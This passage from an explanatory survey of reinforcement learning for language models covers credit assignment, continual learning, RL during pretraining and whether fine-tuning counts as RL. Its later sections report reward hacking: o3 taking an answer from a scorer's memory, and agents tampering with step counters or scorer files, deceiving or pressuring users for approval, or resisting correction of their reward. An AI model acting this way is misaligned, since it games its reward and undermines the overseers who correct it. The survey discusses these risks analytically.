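| Best according to progress advantage | 42.5 | 42.0 | 91.8 | 72.0 | 62.1 |
| Perfect choice | 48.0 | 49.0 | 94.8 | 78.0 | 67.5 |

The method improved results on the shopping and airline service tests, but did no better than a single attempt on the other two. The airline test had only 50 tasks, so each counts for 2 points. The researchers chose how to combine the token scores separately for each test, though they report that one fixed rule still beat the alternatives.

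The proof assumes that the released model is the best policy for its objective, which outsiders can't check. For algorithms without a KL penalty, it also assumes that the probabilities stay close to the reference model's. PPO's clipping only limits movement away from the policy that generated the latest batch, so the model can still move far from the reference model over many updates.

A controlled test supports the theory but also shows how much luck matters. Oh and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on two puzzle games and used the progress advantage to choose one of 128 attempts at each puzzle. In Sokoban, where moves always work, this method chose a successful attempt every time with the true reference model. In FrozenLake, where a move goes as intended only 80% of the time, it beat random choice but fell far short of a perfect choice, because the score is designed to ignore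 luck and so can't identify the attempts that happened to be lucky.

These experiments used the progress advantage to judge finished attempts, not to train an agent. It could not replace the original RL run because it requires a model that has already learned which actions help.

### Classical methods that developers rarely use

The survey compares language model training with standard RL methods and finds that most research uses only a small fraction of those methods.

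| Design choice | Usual in language model training | Rare or untried |
|---|---|---|
| What the program learns | A policy, without a value network | Action values, as in Q-learning |
| Data | Fresh responses, used for a few updates | Replay of old attempts |
| Credit | The final result, shared by every token | Temporal-difference updates |
| Model of the environment | None | A learned model for practice or planning |
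| Discount rate | 1 | Less than 1 |
| Exploration | Random choice of tokens | Search, or rewards for novelty, during training |

In most of RL, methods that learn values are more popular than plain policy gradients, which are noisy. The survey gives two reasons why language models are different. A program can restart any prompt and sample as many responses as it likes, so averaging over them can replace a value network. Omitting that network also saves memory.

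Some gaps have similarly practical causes. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard method for robot control, trains the policy by following the gradient of a value network. Nobody has applied it to language models in this way. Running gradients through a second large model takes a lot of compute, and existing versions for discrete actions are designed for far fewer choices than the 32,000 to 150,000 tokens in a language model's vocabulary.

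Other gaps look easier to fill. With a discount rate of 0.999, a correct answer of 1,000 tokens would receive a reward of about 0.37 and one of 100 tokens about 0.91, so discounting would favour short answers without a separate length penalty. Developers have hardly tested this. They have proposed several rewards for novelty, but nobody has compared them on a shared benchmark. Most exploration varies the wording of a solution more than its strategy.

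Long tasks may bring back some of the older methods. When PPO's λ is 0.95 and the discount rate is 1, a token 100 steps before the end receives only about 0.6% of the final reward's direct signal. VC-PPO and VAPO, two recent variants of PPO, adjust how the signal reaches earlier tokens, and the survey reports clear benefits on long reasoning problems. For agents that rarely succeed, ARPO stores old successes and adds one to a GRPO group when every new attempt has failed.

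Yang and colleagues present these gaps as possibilities and don't assume that every classical method would help. GRPO's popularity makes sense if attempts require few resources and are easy to restart. When restarting is hard, averaging rewards over a group of attempts can't substitute for knowing which states are promising.

### Tasks that a computer can restart

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, a June 2026 essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel asked why models were improving more slowly at operating websites than at coding. Both are easy to check. On a website, for example, a program can check whether an order went through. Patel argues that a task also has to be "grindable", meaning many copies of a model can attempt it in parallel from the same starting point.

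A developer can put a software project in a container, a self-contained copy of a computer's files and programs, and give identical copies to a thousand agents. But if a thousand agents practised the same purchase on Amazon's real website, Amazon would detect and block them. Developers can build imitation websites instead, though in June this was still slow and expensive. Patel expected it to become much easier once AI systems could build the imitations themselves.

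For other skills, there may be nothing to copy. Winning a court case or building a company takes months or years, depends on how other people respond, and happens only once, so GRPO would have no second attempt to compare with the first. DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned from about 5.3 million responses. A law firm that handled 100 cases a year would need 53,000 years to handle that many.

Current spending supports Patel's description. Barber and Denain, in a newsletter from the research organisation Epoch AI, call RL environments central to how leading laboratories train models. They cite a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL*, a 2026 blog post, explains that test sets for agents usually contain a few dozen to a few hundred handmade tasks, enough to measure a model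 but far too few to train one. Researchers are therefore looking for ways to generate environments automatically.

Some training does use the live world. DeepResearcher, a 2025 system, trained a model to answer questions by searching the real web. This is easier than training on purchases, because reading a page usually leaves it unchanged, so attempts barely interfere with one another. Whether a system can repeat or undo an action therefore matters more than whether the action takes place on the real internet.

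The dispute is about how far practice on repeatable tasks transfers to others. Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, argues that AI is improving quickly even at tasks that are hard to check. He says that ease of checking is a matter of degree and that skills models learn on easily checked tasks transfer to others. This is good evidence against the idea that progress stops at mathematics and code. But a benchmark is a task that researchers can repeat, so a rising score is weaker evidence of progress on work that takes years and happens once.

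Patel's forecast has changed since June. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel predicted that AI would be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, largely because it was improving so quickly in areas with checkable results. Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel still said that models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. The two views are compatible if AI systems can do AI research, which offers many repeatable experiments, and find better ways to learn.

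Like language model training, the systems that made RL famous depended on resets. DQN played Atari games that restarted, and AlphaGo began each game of Go from an empty board. Sutton and Barto include such episodic tasks in the standard RL problem. But many real tasks require a system to work without resets, and a system that depends on them lacks that ability.

### What Sutton means by learning

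Richard Sutton, who wrote the textbook with Barto, thinks the gap is much larger. The Dwarkesh Podcast's September 2025 interview, *Richard Sutton*, presented him as believing that language models are a dead end. In Dwarkesh Patel's summary of the argument, language models can't learn on the job, however large they become, so continual learning will require a new architecture that lets an agent learn as it goes, as animals do, without needing a separate training phase.

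The argument depends on what Sutton means by a goal, experience and continual learning. He told an audience at Tsinghua University on 3 December 2026 that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals by adapting one's behaviour, according to *图灵奖得主萨顿清华开炮* (黄, 2026), a report for the Chinese news site Huxiu. In this sense, a goal is something an agent tries to bring about in the world. Sutton had told Patel that predicting the next token is not such a goal, because the prediction does not influence what comes next.

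That objection is strong against pretraining, where the text is already fixed, but weaker against a coding agent trained with RL, whose commands change the files it later reads and whose reward depends on the result.

Sutton uses "experience" to mean the stream of actions an agent takes and the observations and rewards that follow, so a record of what people wrote is someone else's experience. A coding agent's attempts count as its own experience, but they take place in environments that people built, and the agent usually isn't trained on further experience after its release.

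Continual learning means that this process never ends. "All learning is continual," Sutton says in *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, adding that learning is not a special phase. At Tsinghua he called today's models learned machines rather than learning machines.

A model can adapt without changing its weights by using what it reads during a conversation. Developers can train this ability. The survey describes LaMer, which trains an agent over several attempts at a task so that it learns to explore in the early attempts and apply its findings in the later ones. But the model loses this knowledge when the text is gone, and keeping the text takes a lot of memory. At Patel's figure of 320 kilobytes of working memory per token for Llama 3 70B, a million tokens would take 320 gigabytes.

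### "Welcome to the Era of Experience"

In "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (April 2025), Sutton and David Silver, the leader of the AlphaGo project, argued that human data had greatly advanced AI but would not take it much beyond what people already know. They described future agents that would learn over months or years instead of in short conversations, act through more than text, receive rewards from the consequences of their actions, and find their own ways to plan and reason.

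Silver and Sutton acknowledged that training on human data had been powerful, but said it had bypassed much of RL. RLHF replaced estimated values with human judgement, pretraining reduced the need to explore, and reasoning in human language reduced the need for a model of the world. The 2026 survey found many of the same gaps. Silver and Sutton thought the field had given up too much, but the survey shows that developers often had practical reasons to leave these methods out.

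In July 2026 Sutton left Keen Technologies, the startup of programmer John Carmack, to found Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) describes the lab's goal as an agent that learns in real time on about 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain. Sutton called current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient" and said they needed fundamentally new ideas. The founders want the agent to have a trillion parameters, but they have not yet achieved this.

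Sutton and Javed base the project on the idea that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, which they call the big world hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, whatever an agent knows is an approximation that it has to keep updating, so they consider synthetic data "a big mistake". This is a good argument that no finite set of practice environments can prepare an agent for everything, but it doesn't show that such practice is useless. Sutton himself praises AlphaZero, which learned entirely from simulated games.

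In an interview with the Chinese news outlet Yicai (金, 2026, *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿*), Sutton also suggested rewarding an agent for its own learning progress. A baby, for example, examines a toy until it stops learning from it, then moves on. Ordinary robots break too easily to learn by months of trial and error, so Sutton is involved in a Beijing project to build robots that can survive it.

### Learning from one step at a time

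At Tsinghua, Sutton and his student Kris De Asis presented streaming RL, in which an agent learns from each new piece of experience and then throws it away. DQN and SAC also use temporal-difference learning, but they store past experience and train on random samples from it.

Suppose a streaming agent's estimates for the coding task match the table. When the conversion corrupts the file in attempt B, the temporal-difference error is 0 + 0 − 0.6 = −0.6, so the agent immediately lowers its estimate of the value of working without a backup. GRPO can't update the model in response to the mistake until the whole group of attempts has finished.

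De Asis illustrated the drawback of stored experience with a penguin whose wing is on fire. The penguin goes fishing because its algorithm happens to retrieve an enjoyable fishing trip from the day before. Storing 100 million observations would also take about 700 gigabytes, even if each were only a grey image of 84 by 84 pixels.

Streaming methods have come close to batch methods on some video games and simulated robot tasks. De Asis said streaming methods had matched methods such as SAC with about 1/140 of the computing power. These tasks are much smaller than training a large language model, so the figure doesn't show that streaming could replace GRPO there. Streaming methods also learn from one example at a time, so each update carries the full noise of that example, whereas a batch averages much of it out.

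When someone asked De Asis why streaming was worthwhile if batch methods scored higher on some games, he said that batch methods can work very well for training a behaviour that will stay fixed after release, but streaming matters when the machine has to keep adapting. He described learning from one item at a time as an extreme case, chosen for research, and said an agent could also keep some experience for later training.

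### Inborn knowledge

In an October 2025 interview with Patel, Andrej Karpathy questioned the comparison with animals. A newborn zebra can run within minutes, too soon to have learned how by trial and error. Evolution built much of the ability into its brain. Karpathy described pretraining, which gives a model useful knowledge before it starts to act, as a crude substitute for evolution.

This is a good reason to start with human data, since an agent that never succeeds has no successes to reinforce. It doesn't address Sutton's complaint about what happens afterwards, because a zebra keeps learning all its life. Karpathy agreed that current models lack continual learning, and gave this as one reason useful agents would take years to develop.

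### Models that learn after release

Some models already learn from people who are using them. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has a model called Tab that suggests a programmer's next edit. Patel reports that it handles more than 400 million requests a day and learns from which suggestions people accept. In a September 2025 post, Cursor gave an example of a suitable reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for making none. If a programmer accepts a suggestion with probability p, its expected reward is

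0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model should make a suggestion only when p is above 25%.

Tab shows that RL can continue after release, with real people supplying the feedback. But each suggestion gets its own reward immediately, which makes the problem a contextual bandit. Tab also learns the same skill from millions of people, whereas Patel is concerned with an assistant that has to learn how one company works from the little experience it gets there.

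Cursor also updates Composer, a coding agent that works over many turns. The AI researcher Charlie O'Neill, of the model-training company Baseten, took part in Patel's September 2026 discussion *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*. According to 张's Chinese account of the discussion, *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, O'Neill said that Cursor tests a new version of Composer every five hours and releases it if it has improved. This is much closer to continual learning than releasing a new model every few months, but the updates still come in batches and have to pass a fixed set of tests.

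In the June essay, Patel suggested on-policy self-distillation as a way for a model to learn from a single workplace. After a long session, the model with the whole session in its context acts as the teacher, and the same model without that context is the student, which learns to match the teacher's predictions. If the session leads the teacher to give a company's special test command a probability of 0.9, and the student gives it 0.1, training moves the student towards 0.9. The method gives feedback on every token and needs no reward, so it would add continual learning without necessarily adding RL.

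O'Neill reported that hundreds of small updates made models forget general abilities, with both supervised fine-tuning and on-policy distillation. RL updates caused less forgetting because they changed the weights very little, but for the same reason they added little new knowledge. Shenfeld and colleagues also found in experiments that RL kept models close to their starting point.

Sutton calls such forgetting "totally curable" and points to continual backpropagation, a method that repeatedly resets a few little-used units in a neural network. A 2024 study by Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues showed that this helps a network keep learning new tasks. The study is limited evidence for a cure, because being able to learn new tasks is different from remembering old ones. Beren Millidge, another researcher on the podcast, said that a model trained indefinitely from the same base eventually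 stops improving, which is why developers keep training new ones.

### Rewards taken from the world

Silver and Sutton wanted rewards to come from measurements of the world instead of people's opinions of a response. If a user wants to get fitter, the reward might be based on heart rate, hours of sleep and steps walked. A neural network would choose and combine these measurements, and the user would give feedback to correct it when the results were unsatisfactory. A small amount of human feedback could then guide a lot of independent learning.

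Steven Byrnes replied in April 2025 that this left the central problem unsolved. Someone still has to decide which measurements to use, and an agent can raise them in ways the user would hate. An agent rewarded for steps walked could tamper with the step counter, and one rewarded for the user's approval could deceive or pressure the user. A capable agent might also resist a correction to its reward, because the new reward would lead to less of what it currently pursues.

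User feedback is a reasonable way to fix mistakes that people notice and can reverse. Developers already fix many faults this way, and Byrnes expected the same process to keep working on the dishonesty seen in reasoning models at the time. He worried more about future agents that would get nearly all their behaviour from RL. Continual learning might help such an agent, since anything unfamiliar it tries becomes part of its experience. But the agent can't learn in time from an action it can't undo, and those actions are also the hardest to practise in an environment with resets.

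## What counts as reinforcement learning under each definition?

People who disagree about whether RLHF, RLVR or agent training is reinforcement learning often use different definitions of the term. The definitions in use range from one broad enough to cover most of modern machine learning to one strict enough to exclude AlphaGo.

### Definitions from broad to narrow

The broadest definition comes from Paul Christiano, who later led the 2017 experiments on learning from human preferences. Arbital's *Reinforcement learning and linguistic convention* reproduces the note from his blog, and the blog's index page, *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, is dated February 2016. The definition's main assumption is that the algorithm receives its objective as numerical rewards. The environment is whatever computes those rewards, such as a board game, a human reviewer or a program that checks logic formulas.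 Supervised learning is a special case, because a developer can compute rewards from the labels and the loss function.

Christiano knew that this went beyond normal usage. He wanted a term for all learning from concrete feedback and had been using "supervised", which he decided was probably a mistake. He still thought supervised learning was distinct in that the information the algorithm receives does not depend on its behaviour, so it does not need to explore.

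Almost any calculation can meet a definition this loose. *Getting the hang of policy gradients by reframing optimization as RL* recasts general optimisation problems as RL without states, by sampling candidate solutions and making the high-scoring ones more likely. Even fitting a straight line to ten points could count as RL if a program did it this way.

Under Benjamin Recht's recent definition, which follows Thorndike's law of effect, a learner receives an outside score for what it is doing and adjusts. In Interconnects' *Clarifying RL*, written by early 2022, Lambert describes RL as a way to solve problems when the engineer has no direct access to the environment, and sums it up as "act, learn, repeat". He notes that the same loop describes any company that keeps updating its models, for example to choose posts for a news feed. In that example, the feed could be the agent and its users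 the environment, or the other way round.

Sutton and Barto also require trial-and-error search, and they reserve the full reinforcement learning problem for actions whose consequences unfold over time. Sutton also wants learning to continue for as long as the agent acts. Steven Byrnes distinguishes the psychological term, which goes back to Thorndike, from the label used in current AI papers. Under the AI label, GRPO counts as RL because its developers call it RL, while a cat learning to open a box doesn't count.

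### Seven settings compared

The table compares the main kinds of training against these requirements. The AlphaGo row covers the policy network's training on its own games, after learning to imitate experts.

| Setting | Score instead of a target answer | On-policy data | Actions change later states | Credit assignment over time | Learning in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
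| SFT on curated data | Disputed | No | No | Not needed | No |
| Rejection sampling | Disputed | Varies | Text only | No | No |
| DPO on fixed data | Disputed | No | No | Disputed | No |
| RLHF with PPO | Yes | Nearly | Text only | Yes | No |
| GRPO with a verifier | Yes | Nearly | Text only | Disputed | No |
| Multi-turn agents | Yes | Nearly | Yes | Varies | Rarely |

Christiano's definition covers every row of the table. Recht's covers the methods that score the model's own behavior, which excludes SFT and DPO on fixed data. Sutton and Barto's full problem clearly covers only AlphaGo and multi-turn agents. Sutton's requirement that a system learn while it is in use excludes nearly every row.

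Whether rejection sampling counts as RL under the first definition is disputed, because a checker scores every response but the update is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on those that pass. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) proves that, on fresh responses, this update points in the same direction as a REINFORCE step with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey that covers robot learning, disagrees, saying that fitting action labels stays supervised "even when the policy collected them". That is true of the update, but the whole procedure involves trying, scoring and trying again, so it is closer to RL than the update alone suggests.

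Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses in which one is labeled as better. This feedback is evaluative because it ranks the responses without scoring them or marking either as correct, but the model doesn't have to generate the responses itself.

PPO and GRPO are "nearly" on-policy because their samples can be a few updates old. In rejection sampling, the age of the samples varies much more. *CUA-Master* (2026), a system for training agents to operate computers, restarts SFT from the same base model in every round and adds newly verified examples to all the earlier ones, so by the later rounds much of the data is old. It then switches to online RL in working computer environments, where a checker for each task supplies the reward, so the agent's training falls under two rows of the table.

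"Text only" means that a token changes what the model reads next but nothing outside the text. The bandit and token-level versions of the problem differ on this point. In SFT and DPO, the stored text continues the same way regardless of what the model would have written, so the answer for both is no.

Methods differ in how they assign credit for a result to individual tokens or moves. PPO's value network can give each token its own advantage. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, though differences between tokens may emerge over many updates. AlphaGo's policy training also credited every move with the game's final result, while its value network helped with search during matches. DPO's loss compares whole responses, but its second derivation assigns a value to each token. SFT has a target for every token, so there is no delayed result to divide among them. For agents, credit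 assignment depends on whether developers use plain GRPO or a method such as GiGPO.

AlphaGo's weights stayed fixed during its matches, so RL as the field has practised it doesn't require a system to keep learning while in use. Abel and colleagues regard the field's emphasis on finished solutions as a dogma. Agents rarely learn in use, but there are exceptions such as Cursor's Composer, which the company updates every few hours.

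RLHF with PPO and GRPO with a verifier differ only in the credit column, and they differ there because PPO and GRPO assign credit differently, not because the reward comes from a different source. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a practical reason for training the Mellum 2 language model with RLVR instead of RLHF. A program could check the answer to every training prompt, so the developers did not need a reward model whose errors might dominate the gradient.

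A method can also meet the criterion in one of the first two columns but not the other. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026), a December lecture, describes a recipe behind DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra. Developers train a specialist model for each subject, partly with RL, then train a single student model to match the specialists on the student's own responses. The data in that last stage is on-policy, but the specialists supply targets rather than scores.

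### Is supervised fine-tuning already RL?

The strongest claim for SFT appears in the title of a 2025 paper. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, argue that SFT on filtered data maximises a lower bound on the RL objective. Let π₀ be the policy that produced the data, and let R be 1 for a response that passes the filter and 0 otherwise. Because u ≥ 1 + ln u for any positive u, the expected reward satisfies

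E_π[R] = E_π₀[(π/π₀)R] ≥ E_π₀[R(1 + ln(π/π₀))].

Training can change only one term on the right-hand side, E_π₀[R ln π], which is the SFT objective on the successful responses. The two sides are equal when π = π₀, and the bound can loosen as the model moves away from π₀, the source of its data.

Suppose a machine has two levers. The right lever always gives a reward of 1, and the left lever gives a reward of 1 half the time. Pulling each lever 50 times produces 50 wins on the right and about 25 on the left. A model fine-tuned on those wins will pull the right lever two-thirds of the time, for an average reward of 0.83. The best policy is to always pull the right lever, which gives an average reward of 1, but the bound for that policy is minus infinity because it assigns zero probability to the recorded wins on the left.

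Qin and Springenberg's remedy, importance-weighted SFT, gives more weight to successes that the current model is more likely to produce. When the model is trained repeatedly on the stored wins, each weighted by π/π₀, its probability of pulling right rises from 67% to 80%, then 89%, then 94%. Sampling new pulls from each updated policy and training on the wins would give the same sequence, so the weighting substitutes for collecting new data.

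The method reached 66.7% on the 2024 AIME, or 20 of its 30 problems, and Qin and Springenberg report that it is competitive with more advanced RL algorithms on language and robot-control tasks. These results support their practical advice but don't show that plain SFT involves learning from a score. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes ordinary SFT as the special case where every reward is +1 and the data is fixed. If the model had written that data itself, a constant reward would give an expected gradient of zero. The model learns from SFT because the responses came from elsewhere or because someone removed the bad ones first.

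### SFT as an exact-match reward

There is a second derivation that needs no filter. Let y* be the example answer, and give a sampled response a reward of 1 only if it matches y* exactly. Then

∇ln π(y* | x) = E_π[(1/π(y | x)) × 1[y = y*] × ∇ln π(y | x)].

The gradient for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can be written in a form that resembles REINFORCE with an extra weight of 1/π. *GFT* (2026) calls this a "degenerate" form of RL because almost every sample would get a reward of 0.

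*On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) attributes SFT's poor generalisation to the 1/π weight, which becomes very large when the model assigns the example a low probability. It proposes dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), which multiplies each token's loss by the probability of that token. A token with a probability of 0.01 then has a hundredth of its usual influence. This one-line change beat standard SFT on several difficult tests.

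*Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) accepts the equation but disputes what people infer from it. If a training example has a probability of 0.001, the model would sample it about once in a thousand attempts and give it a weight of 1,000, so its average contribution is still 1. The large weight comes only from rewriting the gradient as an average over samples that SFT never draws. Even with the gradient rewritten this way, the model still learns from contexts that somebody else wrote.

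DFT's success is better evidence about how to weight unlikely tokens than about whether SFT was RL all along. DFT multiplies each token's gradient by the token's probability p, and since p∇ln p = ∇p, this changes the objective from ln p to p. MaxRL improved RLVR by moving in the opposite direction, from p towards ln p, but its p was the chance of solving a whole problem. A low p there marked a hard problem worth more attention, while in SFT it may only reflect one writer's unusual choice of word.

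*Beyond Imitation* (2025) links SFT to inverse RL, which infers a reward from examples of good behaviour. It proves that token-level SFT is equivalent to one version of an inverse RL method, IQ-Learn, with a discount rate of 1 and no extra penalty on the reward. Developers can therefore extract a reward for each token from the fine-tuned model and use it for further training. However, they extract this reward after SFT, and the model receives no score during SFT itself.

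Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on curated data counts as RL under Christiano's definition, and the equations support this classification. It does not count under Sutton and Barto's definition, because the model never has to try an answer to find out how good that answer is.

### Reinforcement learning during pretraining

Ordinary pretraining seems the clearest case of learning from right answers, since the text supplies each next token. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) turns the same text into a source of rewards. Given the words "Electric force grows with charge", the model writes out some reasoning, then guesses what follows. It gets a reward of 1 if the guess exactly matches the beginning of the real continuation, here "size", and ends where a token ends. Otherwise it gets 0. The program samples eight attempts at each position and updates the model with GRPO.

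Without the reasoning, this would be next-token prediction with an objective of p instead of ln p. The model has to search for the reasoning, as in RLVR, because the text does not contain it.

The experiment started from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, so it did not pretrain a model, despite its name. It used 4,428 competition mathematics problems with their solutions, and a smaller model picked out the tokens that were hard to predict. On the hardest positions in the test set, the trained model's accuracy was 23.8%. The starting model scored 20.4% when it predicted the token directly but only 1.4% when it reasoned first, so much of the training may have gone into learning the unusual task of reasoning before predicting a token.

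The benefit extended beyond predicting text. On 200 questions with checkable answers, the score rose from 51.2% to 56.3%. After further RLVR on both models, the scores were 52.7% and 58.3%, a difference of about 11 questions. Continued next-token training on the same text cut the starting model's score to 10.7%, but this is a weak baseline because training on text without long reasoning had damaged the ability being tested.

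Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, criticised the reliance on a model that could already reason and applied a different reward to base models. For a thought c before the next token x, the reward is

r = ln p(x | context, c) − ln p̄(x | context),

where p̄ is a slowly updated copy of the model that predicts without the thought. If the thought raises the probability of the real next token from 0.2 to 0.5, the reward is ln 2.5, or 0.92. If it lowers the probability to 0.1, the reward is −0.69. A thought can therefore earn partial credit, and any text will do. The updates apply only to the tokens of the thought.

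The table gives average scores on mathematics and science tests for Qwen3-1.7B-Base. All three versions received the same post-training, SFT followed by RLVR.

| Extra training | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3 | 39.3 |
| Next-token prediction | 30.9 | 39.9 |
| RLP | 36.0 | 42.5 |

RLP's lead over next-token prediction shrank from 5.2 points to 2.6 after both models were post-trained, although Hatamizadeh and colleagues say the gains compound with post-training. Similarly, a 12-billion-parameter Nemotron model's lead in science over its own starting point fell from 22.8 points to 5.6. RLP seems to teach early some of what post-training would teach later, leaving a smaller benefit afterward. RLP still led when next-token prediction used 35 times more data to match RLP's compute.

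*Reinforced Fast Weights via Next-Sequence Prediction* (2026) extends the idea from single tokens to longer continuations. The reward depends on how close a generated passage is in meaning to the real one, so several wordings can be rewarded. The method is for models that store their input in weights they keep updating, so it is a little closer to learning during use.

Another approach keeps the usual RL tasks but starts them earlier. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a model from scratch and applied RL to checkpoints saved during pre-training. RL worked on very early checkpoints and often matched SFT followed by RL. It left general abilities almost unchanged, whereas SFT reduced them. RL widened the range of the model's answers when applied directly to a base checkpoint and narrowed it only after SFT. This may help explain the conflicting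 pass@k results, because many models in those studies had already been through SFT.

*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) reports that models learning to multiply numbers gained nothing from RL that began too early. The two findings are compatible if RL can start once the model produces some correct answers, which happens sooner on some tasks than others. Bansal and colleagues found that pretraining data affected RL's success more than model size did.

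The boundaries between training stages are becoming less useful for classification. Lambert doubts that a base model with almost no training in written reasoning still exists, and says that, on balance, RL now takes more computing power than pretraining. Reflection's Beam model used 6,144 chips for under four weeks of pretraining and about 10,500 for four weeks of RL, so RL took at least 1.7 times as much chip time.

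### What the name changes

Classifying a method as RL does not make all of RL's mathematics apply to it. The REINFORCE identity requires only a score and samples from the current policy. Using stored data requires a correction for the policy that produced it, and the correction fails for responses that policy never gave. Temporal-difference learning and potential-based shaping are useful only when there are intermediate states. A developer who classifies SFT as RL can use the importance weights from the lever example, but does not get a value function.

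According to RL theory, penalising wrong answers in fixed data can also wreck the model, because the objective can keep improving without limit as a wrong answer's probability approaches zero. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* points out that dropping the wrong answers removes this danger but keeps the policy close to its data, so developers need new samples sooner.

The name also affects what readers expect from a paper. Vinitsky (2026), in *RL is bottlenecked by evaluation, not algorithms*, argues that every paper on an RL algorithm makes a claim about generalisation. Results on Atari or GSM8K matter only because they are supposed to carry over to some harder problem, which the paper often leaves unstated. Vinitsky thinks researchers still use variants of PPO after a decade because they have no agreed way to rank algorithms from benchmark results.

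Using "RL" broadly makes it harder to tell how far a result applies. If GRPO beats PPO on school arithmetic, the result may carry over to other tasks with a single final score and easy restarts, but it is weak evidence about a robot that must act without resets. Comparisons are more useful when researchers specify the kind of change they want a method to generalise to. For example, *Physical AI* describes a study of a robot model in which RL, particularly PPO, generalised better than SFT to changes in meaning and execution, but about equally well to changes in appearance.

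In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argues that a system trained with policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO will not necessarily want reward, although the name "reinforcement learning" can suggest this in AI safety. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. An agent trained to eat pizza would be a reward optimiser if it reliably chose the reward when it could have only the reward or the pizza. In REINFORCE, the reward multiplies the gradient, and the policy need not observe or predict it, so training could produce an agent that pursues pizza rather than reward.

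Turner's argument does not rule out reward optimisers. Some policy-gradient training might still produce one, and his essay does not cover agents that plan with a learned prediction of reward, which choose their actions by that prediction. But it does show that we cannot conclude that a method produces reward optimisers just because it uses a reward. We also need to show what that particular method teaches.

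Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) has the same gradient whether a developer describes it as copying or as training on an exact-match reward, so the resulting model is the same. If training by RL in Christiano's broad sense were enough to make a system seek reward, a model trained to copy encyclopaedia articles would seek it too.

The table's columns are a better basis for safety arguments. On-policy scoring can reinforce a trick that nobody demonstrated, as when o3 took an answer from the scorer's memory. SFT on fixed examples doesn't find and reward new tricks in this way. An agent that can reach the scorer's files has a chance to tamper with them, and one that learned during use could pick up new tricks after release.

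Developers can also create a reward without intending to. Suppose people publish the outputs they like from one model, and its successor trains on them. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* proves that choosing which outputs to keep acts as a reward of 1 or 0, with an extra weighted term for text from elsewhere. A company may call this supervised training, but the training still reinforces whatever users choose to share, under a reward that nobody has written down or tested.
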